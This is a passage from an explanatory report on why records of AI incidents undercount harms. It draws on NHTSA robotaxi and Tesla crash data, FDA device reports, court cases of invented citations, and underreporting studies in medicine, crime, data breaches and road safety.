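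Even a comparison of Tesla with its own past is difficult. 快科技's *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), a Chinese news report on Electrek's figures, gives 476 Tesla crashes for the first half of 2025 and 826 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 73%. More driving would explain some of the increase. The narrower rules since June 2025 should have reduced the count, so the like-for-like increase may be larger. But Tesla told NHTSA in 2025 that it had fixed a fault in its data collection, and a repaired system would report more crashes even if the true number had not changed. Tesla has the mileage figures that would help separate these explanations, but it has not published an independently audited version.

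### Late and incomplete reports

A legal duty to report does not guarantee that a report is accurate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her as well, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise told NHTSA about the crash, but its first reports left out the dragging, which was the detail that revealed most about the software. In 2024, it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and later a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. Someone who only counted reports would not have noticed the omission, because the crash was on file from the start.

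Claims Journal (2025) reported in August that NHTSA had found numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crash, although the rules at the time generally required companies to report within one or five days of learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. In October, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than 100 potentially late reports, and asked the company to explain each one.

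The letter gives an unusual view of how a company finds out about its own crashes. Besides data from the cars, Tesla had listed sources such as a verbal message from an employee, a customer's request for personal data, and another federal agency. NHTSA asked about interruptions to Tesla's computer systems, faults in its cars' communication modules, and a batch of older data that Tesla had begun searching for missed crashes. It also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla had not reported it. Tesla had blamed the crash on a drunk driver. The inquiry was still open in July 2026.

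Figures for recent months are also provisional, because some reports arrive late. Electrek counted 207 Tesla crashes for May 2026, then a monthly record, and 快科技 reports that the newest data release had raised the May figure by 139. In the earlier release, May would have looked unusually quiet.

### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, according to Lambert, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Without the version, a reader cannot tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD. NHTSA says the law bars it from releasing information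 while a confidentiality claim stands, although its chief counsel can reject a claim.

Some of these crashes made the news, but as ordinary accidents, with no mention of the software. The official file recorded the deaths but obscured what happened. Lambert matches the details that remain public, including the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash, with local press reports that describe the events. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected with Autopilot or FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an investigation had identified another three. People compiling a database from news stories about AI would have had no reason to include any of the seven.

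The redactions matter less to NHTSA, which sees the full text. In October 2024, reports under the order led it to investigate whether FSD fails to notice when fog, glare or dust blinds its cameras. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A few informative reports may be enough for an agency that wants an early warning of defects, but an outsider who wants to know whether one system is safer than another needs much more data.

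### Too many crashes and too few miles

Unlike most AI records, robotaxi reports include events too minor for anyone else to write down. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to compare robotaxi reports with crashes that human drivers report to the police. It discarded a quarter of the separate records because the event was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the rest to be less serious than the crashes people normally report. That left about one record in six (0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 0.17).

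The resulting study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. If the 22% share also holds for Waymo, an analyst who skipped the severity check would have concluded the opposite, that its cars crashed about 45% more often than human drivers (0.32 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 1.45). The comparison still depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report, and human drivers don't report all of those crashes to the police.

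The researchers could make it only because they had mileage from Waymo and readable narratives, which they coded by hand. They think hand-coding will be unsustainable as fleets grow. Nobody could apply the same method to Tesla's redacted reports. NHTSA does not require any company to submit its mileage or fleet size, and in 2026 it declined to add that requirement. It argued that the order is an early-warning mechanism, and that collecting mileage would add to the burden and change the program's focus. It also declined to collect reports of near misses.

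### Medical devices that work as designed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps reports of injuries and faults in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

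Few of the reports concern AI. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 had any adverse events on file. Those 36 had 489 events in total: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have been safe, little used, or wrong in ways that nobody reported, and MAUDE has no usage figures to help distinguish these possibilities.

Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023), in *More than algorithms*, read 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Mammography systems were prominent among them. In 82% of the events, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as an image the software could not use. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to harm a patient. Staff notice at once when a scan fails, and they know whom to call. They are much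 less likely to notice when the software gives a wrong answer from a clear scan, or when a colleague trusts the software too much.

A wrong answer rarely looks like a malfunction because the FDA clears these devices with a known error rate. Suppose a program for reading mammograms detects 90% of cancers. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, it will miss six. If a hospital then changes its scanner and the program begins to miss 12, each additional miss looks like one of the expected six. The cancer may come to light a year or more later, and the radiologist who agreed with the program appears to have made the mistake. Somebody has to compare the program's results with later diagnoses across thousands of patients to see that the misses have doubled. MAUDE relies on reports of individual events, so it is badly suited to finding such a change.

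Recalls give a somewhat different impression. TechTarget describes a study that matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Such errors can evidently be detected, perhaps because a manufacturer can test its product against known answers without waiting for a doctor to complain. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but they may also sell more units of each, and the number of devices doesn't show how many patients each one serves.

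The reports that do reach MAUDE are often incomplete. StarFish Medical, which develops medical devices, complains that they frequently omit the date and place of the event. Without the date, an analyst cannot tell whether errors began after a software update, and without the place, it is hard to tell whether five reports come from five hospitals with the same problem or from one hospital that reports conscientiously.

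### Courts, where an opponent checks the work

Legal cases invented by chatbots are among the best-documented failures of language models, even though no regulator requires lawyers to report them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, the airline's lawyers told a federal court in New York that they could not find several of the decisions cited against their client. ChatGPT had made them up. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the two lawyers responsible and their firm. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, now collects such rulings from around the world in a public database, which passed 500 cases by the end of 2025 and is still growing.

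Courts leave a full record of AI errors without a reporting rule because lawyers benefit from exposing their opponents' mistakes. A lawyer can often prove within a few minutes of searching that a precedent cited by the other side does not exist, which may win the argument and embarrass the opponent. The judge often then describes the error in a published ruling.

Now suppose an employee asks the same chatbot for a summary of employment law and pastes the answer, including an invented case, into a memo for a manager. The manager has no opposing lawyer to check the memo and probably no subscription to a legal database. If the company acts on the memo and nothing goes wrong, nobody will find the error. If a colleague finds it, the company corrects the memo and has no reason to tell anyone. A ranking of professions by recorded AI errors would therefore put law near the top, even if accountants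 and engineers received false answers just as often.

The court record has its own omissions. A database of rulings will miss a false citation if the parties settle, the lawyer withdraws the document in time, or the judge ignores the citation and decides the case on other grounds. Countries that publish few rulings will seem to have few offenders. Invented cases are also easier to catch than real cases that a chatbot has described wrongly, since a checker has to read the decision to find a wrong description. Wider use of AI and closer checking would both increase the number of rulings. These causes are hard to separate because courts do not know how many filings lawyers write with AI, and judges now know what to look for.

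### Decisions that the person affected cannot see

Hiring, credit and welfare have none of these advantages. A rejected job applicant usually receives a short email or nothing. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but they do not have to disclose that a model made the decision. A welfare claimant can often appeal, but a successful appeal corrects one decision and may leave the system behind it unchanged.

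People who suspect an algorithm treated them unfairly often have little evidence. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In 2025, a US federal judge allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, a figure that became public only because of the lawsuit. Not all of those rejections involved AI, and most were no doubt legitimate. But if even one in 10,000 was unfair, that would be 110,000 harms, far more than the combined entries in the three public databases.

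The table compares the five kinds of record under American rules.

| | Who is likely to detect a failure | Who must report it | What the public can see | Exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | The operator, from the vehicle's sensors | Companies named in NHTSA's order | Monthly data, with some redactions | Not required; Waymo publishes its mileage |
| Driver assistance | The manufacturer, if the car transmits data; otherwise the owner | Companies named in NHTSA's order, once they learn of the crash | Monthly data; Tesla withholds nearly all narratives | Not required; no audited mileage from Tesla |
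| AI medical devices | Hospital staff for obvious faults; often nobody for a wrong prediction | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Individual reports in MAUDE, often with missing fields | None in MAUDE |
| Court filings | Opposing lawyers and judges | Nobody | Filings and published rulings | Number of filings, but not how many used AI |
| Hiring, credit and welfare | Often nobody; sometimes an auditor or a claimant's lawyer | Usually nobody | Lawsuits, audits and press investigations | Held by employers, lenders, agencies and their suppliers |

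## Reports checked against an independent count: medicine, crime and roads

In medicine, crime and road safety, researchers have estimated underreporting by counting the same events again with a method that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. These comparisons are the best available evidence of how much a record can omit and which events it is most likely to omit.

### How a second count works

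Suppose a hospital's staff submit 12 reports of bad drug reactions in one month. Researchers then read every patient's file for that month and find 100 reactions, 10 of which match a staff report. The reporting probability is 10 out of 100, or 10%.

The two unmatched reports concern reactions that the researchers missed, so even the second count is incomplete. If nobody noted a reaction in the file, the researchers cannot find it, and the staff probably did not report it either. Nurses who file a report may also write fuller notes, which would make reported reactions easier to find than unreported ones. Both problems make the staff's reporting look better than it is. A broad definition of harm has the opposite effect, because researchers who count every mild rash will find many more unreported reactions than researchers who count only rashes that needed treatment.

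### Drug reactions

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect a side effect. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the results of a more intensive search. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

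Estimates of the true number of reactions depend heavily on where in that range the unreported share falls. An analyst has to multiply the number of reports by about 5.6 if 82% of reactions go unreported, and by 50 if 98% do.

In general practice, doctors seem to report the more serious drug reactions more often. Across five studies, the median share of missing reports was 95% for all reactions but 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, though, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In another 19 studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%. These medians come from different sets of studies, so small gaps between them mean little.

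Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a severe drug reaction in which the skin dies and comes away in sheets. Many patients do not survive. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them, or about 27. Doctors are unlikely to have missed the other cases or thought them unimportant.

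Other groups of severe reactions were reported much more often. At one Australian hospital, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. In a study of several Australian hospitals, staff had reported 44% of 222 life-threatening allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, though to the hospitals' own systems rather than a national one. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* (Chen, Faviez and colleagues, 2018) cites an American estimate that the FDA received reports of 20% to 33% of the minimum expected number of serious events. All of these figures concern serious harm from medicines, and they range from 4% to 72%.

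The reports that do arrive can also misrepresent what a drug usually does. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares two records of side effects from the same glaucoma eye drops. The researchers work for Laboratorios Sophia, which makes the drops. One record came from active surveillance, in which the company telephoned 246 patients in Peru three times over 60 days and asked about side effects. The other contained reports that people in Latin America and the Caribbean had sent in unprompted over five and a half years.

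| Glaucoma drops | Patients whom the company telephoned | Reports that people sent in |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 94 | 75 |
| Eye irritation | 81% | 25% |
| Moderate or severe | 0% | 24% |
| Not listed in the product information | 3% | 25% |

Per dose, the telephone calls turned up almost 17,000 times as many reactions as spontaneous reporting did. For a brand of artificial tears, whose side effects were milder, the ratio was about 28,000. Both ratios are rough, because the company knew how many doses it had sold but not how many patients had used the products, and the telephone study covered only one of the countries. The mix of reactions can be compared without knowing the number of doses. The telephone study found 76 cases of eye irritation and 18 other reactions, while the spontaneous reports included 19 and 56. So a case of eye irritation was about one-twelfth as likely to be reported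 as another reaction ((76 ÷ 18) ÷ (19 ÷ 56) ≈ 12).

The drops mainly sting, but hardly anyone reports this because everyone who uses them knows it. Someone who read only the spontaneous reports would therefore think that the drops cause a wide variety of mostly unusual problems.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

Hospitals keep a file on every patient, and outsiders can review a sample of these files. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used 302 harmful events that doctors had identified in a national sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event.

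The hospitals provided information on 293 of the events, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of these, or 14%. All 189 hospitals had such a system, and the administrators whom the inspectors interviewed said they relied on it heavily. Staff were no more likely to report the most severe events, having reported two of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. The 16 they did not report included four deaths from excessive bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

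The type of event mattered much more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a definite moment, whereas catheter infections develop over days and nurses see many of them. Some administrators told the inspectors that this uneven reporting leads hospitals to spend too much on preventing falls and too little on problems that are harder to detect, such as blood clots.

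In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the check for patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals captured 94 of the 266 events (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%. Again, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

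The reporting probabilities of 14% in 2012 and at least 35% in the later study are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems and the later one also includes other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at looking for harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the results as similar to those of a decade earlier, but allows that hospitals may have improved.

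Even when a hospital captures an event, it may not report it to regulators. In a companion study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspectors judged that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities. The hospitals had reported five. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that regulators can have records of far fewer events than hospitals do.

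HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers far more cases. American nursing homes must record each resident's falls in a standard assessment, and must complete one whenever a resident goes into hospital. The hospital separately bills Medicare, using codes for the fall and the injury. The inspectors matched the two sets of records over one year and found 42,236 falls that led to a major injury and a hospital stay. The nursing homes had left 18,369 of them, or 43%, out of their assessments.

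These were serious injuries, the homes had a legal duty to report them, and the government already held the evidence in another file. Homes failed to report 54% of falls among residents who stayed for up to 100 days and 27% among those who stayed longer. They missed 55% among residents under 65 and 38% among those aged 85 or over. The share they missed also varied by state and type of owner.

The government publishes each home's fall rate on a website meant to help families choose. HHS OIG found that the homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported the falls in its sample, and concluded that under-reporting probably explains the low rates. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate may therefore have chosen one that failed to report falls. HHS OIG could not recalculate the published rates, because they also include falls that did not lead to a Medicare-paid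 hospital stay.

### Crime that the police never hear about

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that happen but never enter the official record. They estimate it by surveying the public. Since 1973, interviewers for the US National Crime Victimization Survey have asked a large random sample of people aged 12 or over living in households what crimes they have experienced and whether anyone told the police.

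According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2025), Americans experienced 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2024, and the police learned of 11.2 of them, or 48%. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* breaks this down by offence. Based on the 48% average, an analyst would multiply reports by about 2.1 to estimate the true number. The last column below shows the result for each offence if the true number is 1,000 and the analyst uses that one multiplier for all of them.

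| Offence | Share that reached the police | Reports from 1,000 offences | Estimate with the average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | 240 | 500 |
| Simple assault | 40% | 400 | 830 |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 690 | 1,440 |
| Robbery | 73% | 730 | 1,520 |

The four offences are equally common in this example. In the raw reports, robbery appears three times as common as rape and sexual assault, and after the correction it still does. Multiplying every count by the same number makes the total more realistic but does not correct any comparison between offences.

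Crime victims in England and Wales are just as selective about what they report. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the crime survey there, has found that fewer than one in seven frauds reach the police or the national fraud reporting centre. Fewer than one in six victims of rape or assault by penetration told the police. Owners report most stolen cars, no doubt partly because insurers require it.

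The police can also fail to record offences that victims report. In 2014, inspectors of the English and Welsh police checked calls and other contacts from the public against the crime register. They estimated that forces had left out 19% of reported crimes, including a third of reported violent offences. The official statistics regulator had already withdrawn its quality mark from the police figures.

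The police then improved their recording, and recorded violence in England and Wales rose from about 0.6 million offences in the year to March 2014 to about 2.1 million in the year to March 2022. Part of the increase came from offences that had previously made up little of the total, such as harassment and malicious messages. The survey, whose questions stay much the same however the police record crime, showed no comparable rise in violence, whereas the police figures alone would have suggested that it had more than tripled.

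The two American counts have also diverged. For 2022, the FBI first announced that violent crime known to the police had fallen by 1.7%, while the survey's rate of violent crime rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000. According to Watford's *New federal data reinforces nationwide drop in crime since pandemic peak*, the rate of violent offences known to the police fell by 5.8% in 2024. In the survey, the proportion of people who were victims of violent crime was about the same as in 2023, but among those aged 12 to 17 it rose from 1.45% to 1.95%.

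Both counts can be right even when they diverge. The FBI's violent crime total includes murder and leaves out simple assault, while the survey includes simple assault and leaves out murder. If schoolchildren hit each other more often while robberies and shootings become rarer, the survey total can hold steady as the police total falls. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that violent crime fell by a further 9.3% in 2025. That fall is too large to dismiss, but the police figures alone cannot rule out that victims reported a smaller share of crimes.

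Surveys also miss some crimes. They leave out people in prison and people who live on the street, and a woman may not tell an interviewer about her husband's violence while he is in the next room. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. When the US government redesigned its survey in 2024, it gave the old questionnaire to one part of the sample and the new one to another, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* explains. This lets analysts measure how much of any change in the results comes from the new questions. The OECD could make a similar comparison for AIM by running its old and new software on the same articles for a year.

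### Crashes and the comparison with Waymo

American police hear about nearly every fatal crash but miss many of the rest. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., 2023), a report for NHTSA, estimates that drivers don't report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. The estimates rely partly on a telephone survey of drivers. Unlike in hospitals, severity makes a large difference to reporting, because a bad crash blocks the road and brings an ambulance, so the police find out whether or not the drivers want them to.

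Robotaxi operators must report even minor crashes, so a fair comparison with human drivers has to allow for the crashes that people never report. Waymo's own researchers tried to do this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). They found that Waymo's cars had about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% below the human benchmark of 2.8. That benchmark included an allowance for crashes that drivers had not reported. If the allowance assumes that 32% of crashes go unreported, police reports alone would have given a human rate of about 1.9 (2.8 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would have been a little under 70% lower.

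The national figure of 32% may be wrong for the three cities in the study, Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. If human drivers there left only 10% of injury crashes unreported, Waymo's rate would be about 72% lower than theirs; if they left half unreported, it would be about 84% lower. The conclusion that Waymo had fewer injury crashes holds under any of these assumptions because the difference was already large before the correction. A 20% difference would have been much less secure, since other errors could easily have cancelled it out.

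Waymo employees made the adjustment, which favours Waymo, so the IIHS study is a useful check. It removed minor Waymo crashes instead of adding unreported human ones, and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, roughly the reduction Waymo reported.

### Why people say nothing

People often fail to report a harm because they do not think of it as one. When HHS OIG asked hospital administrators to explain the missing events, they said that 62% of all events in the sample went unreported because staff did not consider them reportable. In some cases, nobody had made an obvious mistake. In others, the harm was a known side effect, minor, or so common that staff had stopped noticing it. Another 25% were events that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff were too busy or expected a colleague to report the event.

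Doctors give similar explanations for not reporting drug reactions. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% said they would not report a reaction if it was already well known, 71% if it was too trivial, and 66% if its cause was uncertain. But 81% would probably report a serious and previously unknown reaction to a new drug. This selective reporting suits a regulator that wants early warning of new dangers, but it is much less helpful to anyone who wants to know how often a drug harms people.

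Fear of blame seems to matter less than ignorance of what to report. Aung and colleagues also describe a review of 50 studies of health professionals, which linked under-reporting to such ignorance in 95% of the studies and to fear in only 24%. But people may be reluctant to admit fear in a questionnaire, and its importance probably depends on where they work. In Hailu and Mohammed's *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (2020), 47% of health professionals on average agreed that fear of legal liability affected their reporting. A third did not know how to report, and others thought a single report would make no difference or complained that the regulator never replied.

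Patients have even less reason to know that a reporting system exists. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (2023). In ten of them, patients did not know that they could report a reaction, did not realise that reporting was important, or had not recognised the reaction. Others found the process too much trouble, assumed that their doctor would handle it, or saw no point once they felt better. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report. A system that relies on patients will therefore receive fewer reports of harm to people with little schooling, even if they suffer more of it.

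Crime victims more often make a deliberate choice. *Victimizations Not Reported to the Police, 2006–2010* (Langton and colleagues, 2012) examined violent crimes that Americans did not report to the police. In 34% of cases, the victim dealt with the crime another way, such as by telling a school or an employer. In 18%, the victim thought it was not important enough to report, and in 16%, the victim believed the police would not or could not help. In another 13%, the victim feared reprisals or did not want to get the offender into trouble.

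These reasons call for different remedies. Confidentiality helps a nurse who fears punishment, but not one who thinks an infection is a normal part of hospital life. HHS OIG recommended that health agencies draw up a list of potentially reportable events so that staff would recognise them. A crime victim who expects the police to do nothing will need to see them get some results before reporting.

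### When publicity adds reports

Publicity can have the opposite effect and produce reports of harm that a product did not cause. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone that about 70,000 New Zealanders took, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but not its active one. According to *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. Newspapers and television had covered patients' complaints, but tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets.

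Faasse and colleagues (2012) later compared reports from the same episode before and after television news items about the tablets. Only the symptoms mentioned in the broadcasts became more common in the reports. Some patients may have blamed the tablets for ordinary aches and tiredness that they had just noticed or had had for years. The patients were not lying, and a few may have reacted badly to a new ingredient, but the increase in reports was useless as a measure of how dangerous the tablets were.

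Publicity can also prompt true reports that people would not otherwise have made. Levy and Mattsson, in *The Effects of Social Movements*, estimated that the #MeToo movement raised the number of sexual offences reported to the police in rich countries by roughly 10%. Most victims of sexual assault do not go to the police, so many genuine offences had gone unreported.

These two episodes look alike in the official record, because in both a subject gets into the news and the number of reports jumps. An independent count can distinguish them. If a victim survey finds as many assaults as before but victims reported a higher share of them, reporting has improved. If doctors examine a random sample of patients on the new tablets and find no more illness than among patients on the old ones, the extra reports were a false alarm.

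Both effects may occur in reports about AI. After a widely reported lawsuit over a suicide, other families may look through a relative's messages and find chatbot conversations they would otherwise have missed. Some of these conversations will explain the death, while others will show only that the person used a chatbot, as more than a billion people do. News-based databases would record both kinds of story in much the same way.

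### What carries over to AI

Medicine's figure of 94% does not apply directly to AI incidents, because it comes from a setting where a trained observer sees the patient, a reporting form exists and a regulator wants to receive it. Most people harmed by an AI system have none of these, so the share of cases that go unreported is probably higher for harms such as a false answer or an unfair rejection. For fatal robotaxi crashes in American cities, 94% would be far too high.

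The pattern of what people leave out does seem likely to carry over to AI. People tend to report what is new, sudden and surprising, and to ignore what they have come to expect. Chatbots' false answers are like stinging eye drops in this way. Most users know that chatbots make things up, and few would think of reporting it. A record of AI incidents will therefore tend to overstate the strange failures of new products and understate the routine failures of familiar ones. The hospital figures also undermine the hope that a database catches the worst cases even if it misses the small ones. That hope is reasonable for road deaths, which the police investigate anyway, but much less reasonable for harm that looks like illness or bad luck.

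Attributing harm to an AI system is harder than attributing it to a drug. A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and see whether the symptoms go away, and can use a standard questionnaire to judge how likely the drug is to be the cause. Even so, of 999 drug reaction reports in a Brazilian study that Aung and colleagues cite, only 4.4% were complete enough for someone to assess the cause. A rejected job applicant cannot make the employer repeat the selection without the AI software. A chatbot user can repeat a question, but the answer varies from one attempt to the next, and the provider may have changed the model since.

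The closest equivalent to a patient file is the log of a user's conversations, which the provider holds. Reviewers could read a random sample and count the answers that were false or dangerous. But a patient file usually records what happened to the patient after treatment, while a chat log normally ends when the user stops typing. Reviewers could therefore measure bad answers quite well but harm only poorly. They would see, for example, that a chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, but not whether anyone took it. Outsiders would also need the provider's permission to read the logs, whereas hospitals could not so easily refuse the federal inspectors.

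A survey of the public would avoid that obstacle. It would work best for harms that victims recognise, such as a fake nude image or a scam call in a relative's voice, and would miss people who never learned that an algorithm had turned them down. It would also need a very large sample. In 2024, 1.45% of Americans aged 12 or over were victims of violent crime, so a survey of 10,000 people would find about 145 of them. If one person in 5,000 had suffered a serious AI harm that year, the same survey would find about two.

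In some fields, a second count is possible with existing records. Most American court filings are public, so a researcher could draw 1,000 at random, look up every case they cite, and note which citations are false. Comparing the results with the judges' rulings would give the share of false citations that courts notice. The count would not depend on whether the opposing side spotted the errors. That share would apply only to court filings, though. If nursing homes report falls by long-stay residents so much more often than falls by short-stay residents in the same buildings, there is little reason to think that a reporting probability from the courts would fit hospitals or banks.

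## The same events under different reporting cultures

Groups that face the same kind of event under the same rule can also differ widely in how likely they are to report it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides a good test. An organisation that loses control of personal data, because hackers stole it or an employee posted a letter to the wrong address, must notify its national regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

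### Data breaches and drug reactions

Dutch organisations sent 39,773 of these notifications in the year to 27 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Romania has almost the same population, about 18 million, but its organisations sent about 250. The table gives the rates for ten of the countries in the survey.

| Country | Breach notifications per 100,000 people |
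|---|---|
| Netherlands | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 112.9 |
| Sweden | 82.8 |
| Germany | 41.0 |
| France | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 10.2 |
| Spain | 6.4 |
| Italy | 4.0 |
| Romania | 1.4 |

The Dutch rate is 163 times the Romanian one. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in breaches, since the Dutch do more of their business online. But even if Dutch organisations had five times as many breaches per person, the share they report would still have to be about 33 times as large to explain the gap. Belgium is a better comparison because it borders the Netherlands and has similar incomes and internet use. The Dutch rate is 22 times the Belgian one, and it is hard to believe that Dutch organisations have breaches 22 times as often.

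Each organisation judges for itself whether a breach is risky enough to report. Dutch organisations may report every misdirected letter, while Belgian ones may report only breaches that look serious. If so, most of the missing Belgian reports concern trivial breaches, and few organisations there are hiding anything. But the counts would look the same if Belgian organisations were concealing serious breaches.

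The figures have other weaknesses. Population is a poor measure of exposure for Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. DLA Piper also had only part-year figures for several countries, including the Netherlands and Belgium, and assumed that notifications continued at the same daily rate. Some regulators have changed how they record notifications. Bulgaria's total since 2018 is 854, and about 380 came in the latest year. These problems are unlikely to explain a 22-fold gap, but they could easily reverse the order of two countries with similar rates.

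Across all the countries, notifications rose by 22% in a year, to 443 a day. DLA Piper is not sure why. It mentions more cyberattacks, which would mean more harm, but also media attention and new laws with their own reporting duties, which could increase reports even if harm stayed the same.

Reports of drug reactions vary in a similar way. Ghana's national centre received 13 reports per million people in 2012 and 126 in 2018, according to a newsletter from the country's drug regulator. Specialists often use 200 per million as the benchmark for a system that works well. A review of 43 studies found that drug reactions put people in hospital about as often in developing countries as in developed ones, so Ghana's low figures do not mean its medicines are safer.

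In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2023), Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues looked for the missing reports in Ho, a Ghanaian municipality of about 219,000 people. They found about 1,230 suspected reactions between 2015 and 2019, of which only 36 had reached the national centre. Of the missing reports, 1,188 were in the municipal health office. They came from public health programmes such as school deworming, and nobody had forwarded them. If the office had done so, Ho would have passed the 200 mark every year. Only 18 of the 41 health workers interviewed knew about the reporting system and how reports were supposed to move through it. The study also gives a national rate of 64 per million for 2018, about half the newsletter's figure, so Ghana's improvement may be smaller than it appears.

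A high-income country can pass the same benchmark because of a false alarm, as New Zealand did when a scare over its thyroid tablets produced more than 200 reports per million people a year about that one drug.

### Recorded rape in Sweden

Police in Sweden recorded 193 sexual offences per 100,000 people in 2023, the highest rate in the EU. Hungary had the lowest, with 6. The figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and are reported in the Kildare Nationalist's *Ireland among EU countries with highest rate of violent assaults, figures show*. People often cite Sweden's ranking as evidence that the country is unusually dangerous for women. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå) receives so many questions about the ranking that it studied rape statistics across Europe.

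*Reported and cleared rapes in Europe* (Holmberg and Lewenhagen, 2020) found that European countries counted rapes differently. Many required violence for an act to count as rape. Swedish law also covered sex with someone in a particularly vulnerable state, such as heavy intoxication, and about 40% of the rapes of women that Swedish police recorded in 2016 were of this kind. Swedish police also record every report in which a person says a rape took place, whereas police in many other countries leave out reports that they do not believe or that fall short of the legal definition.

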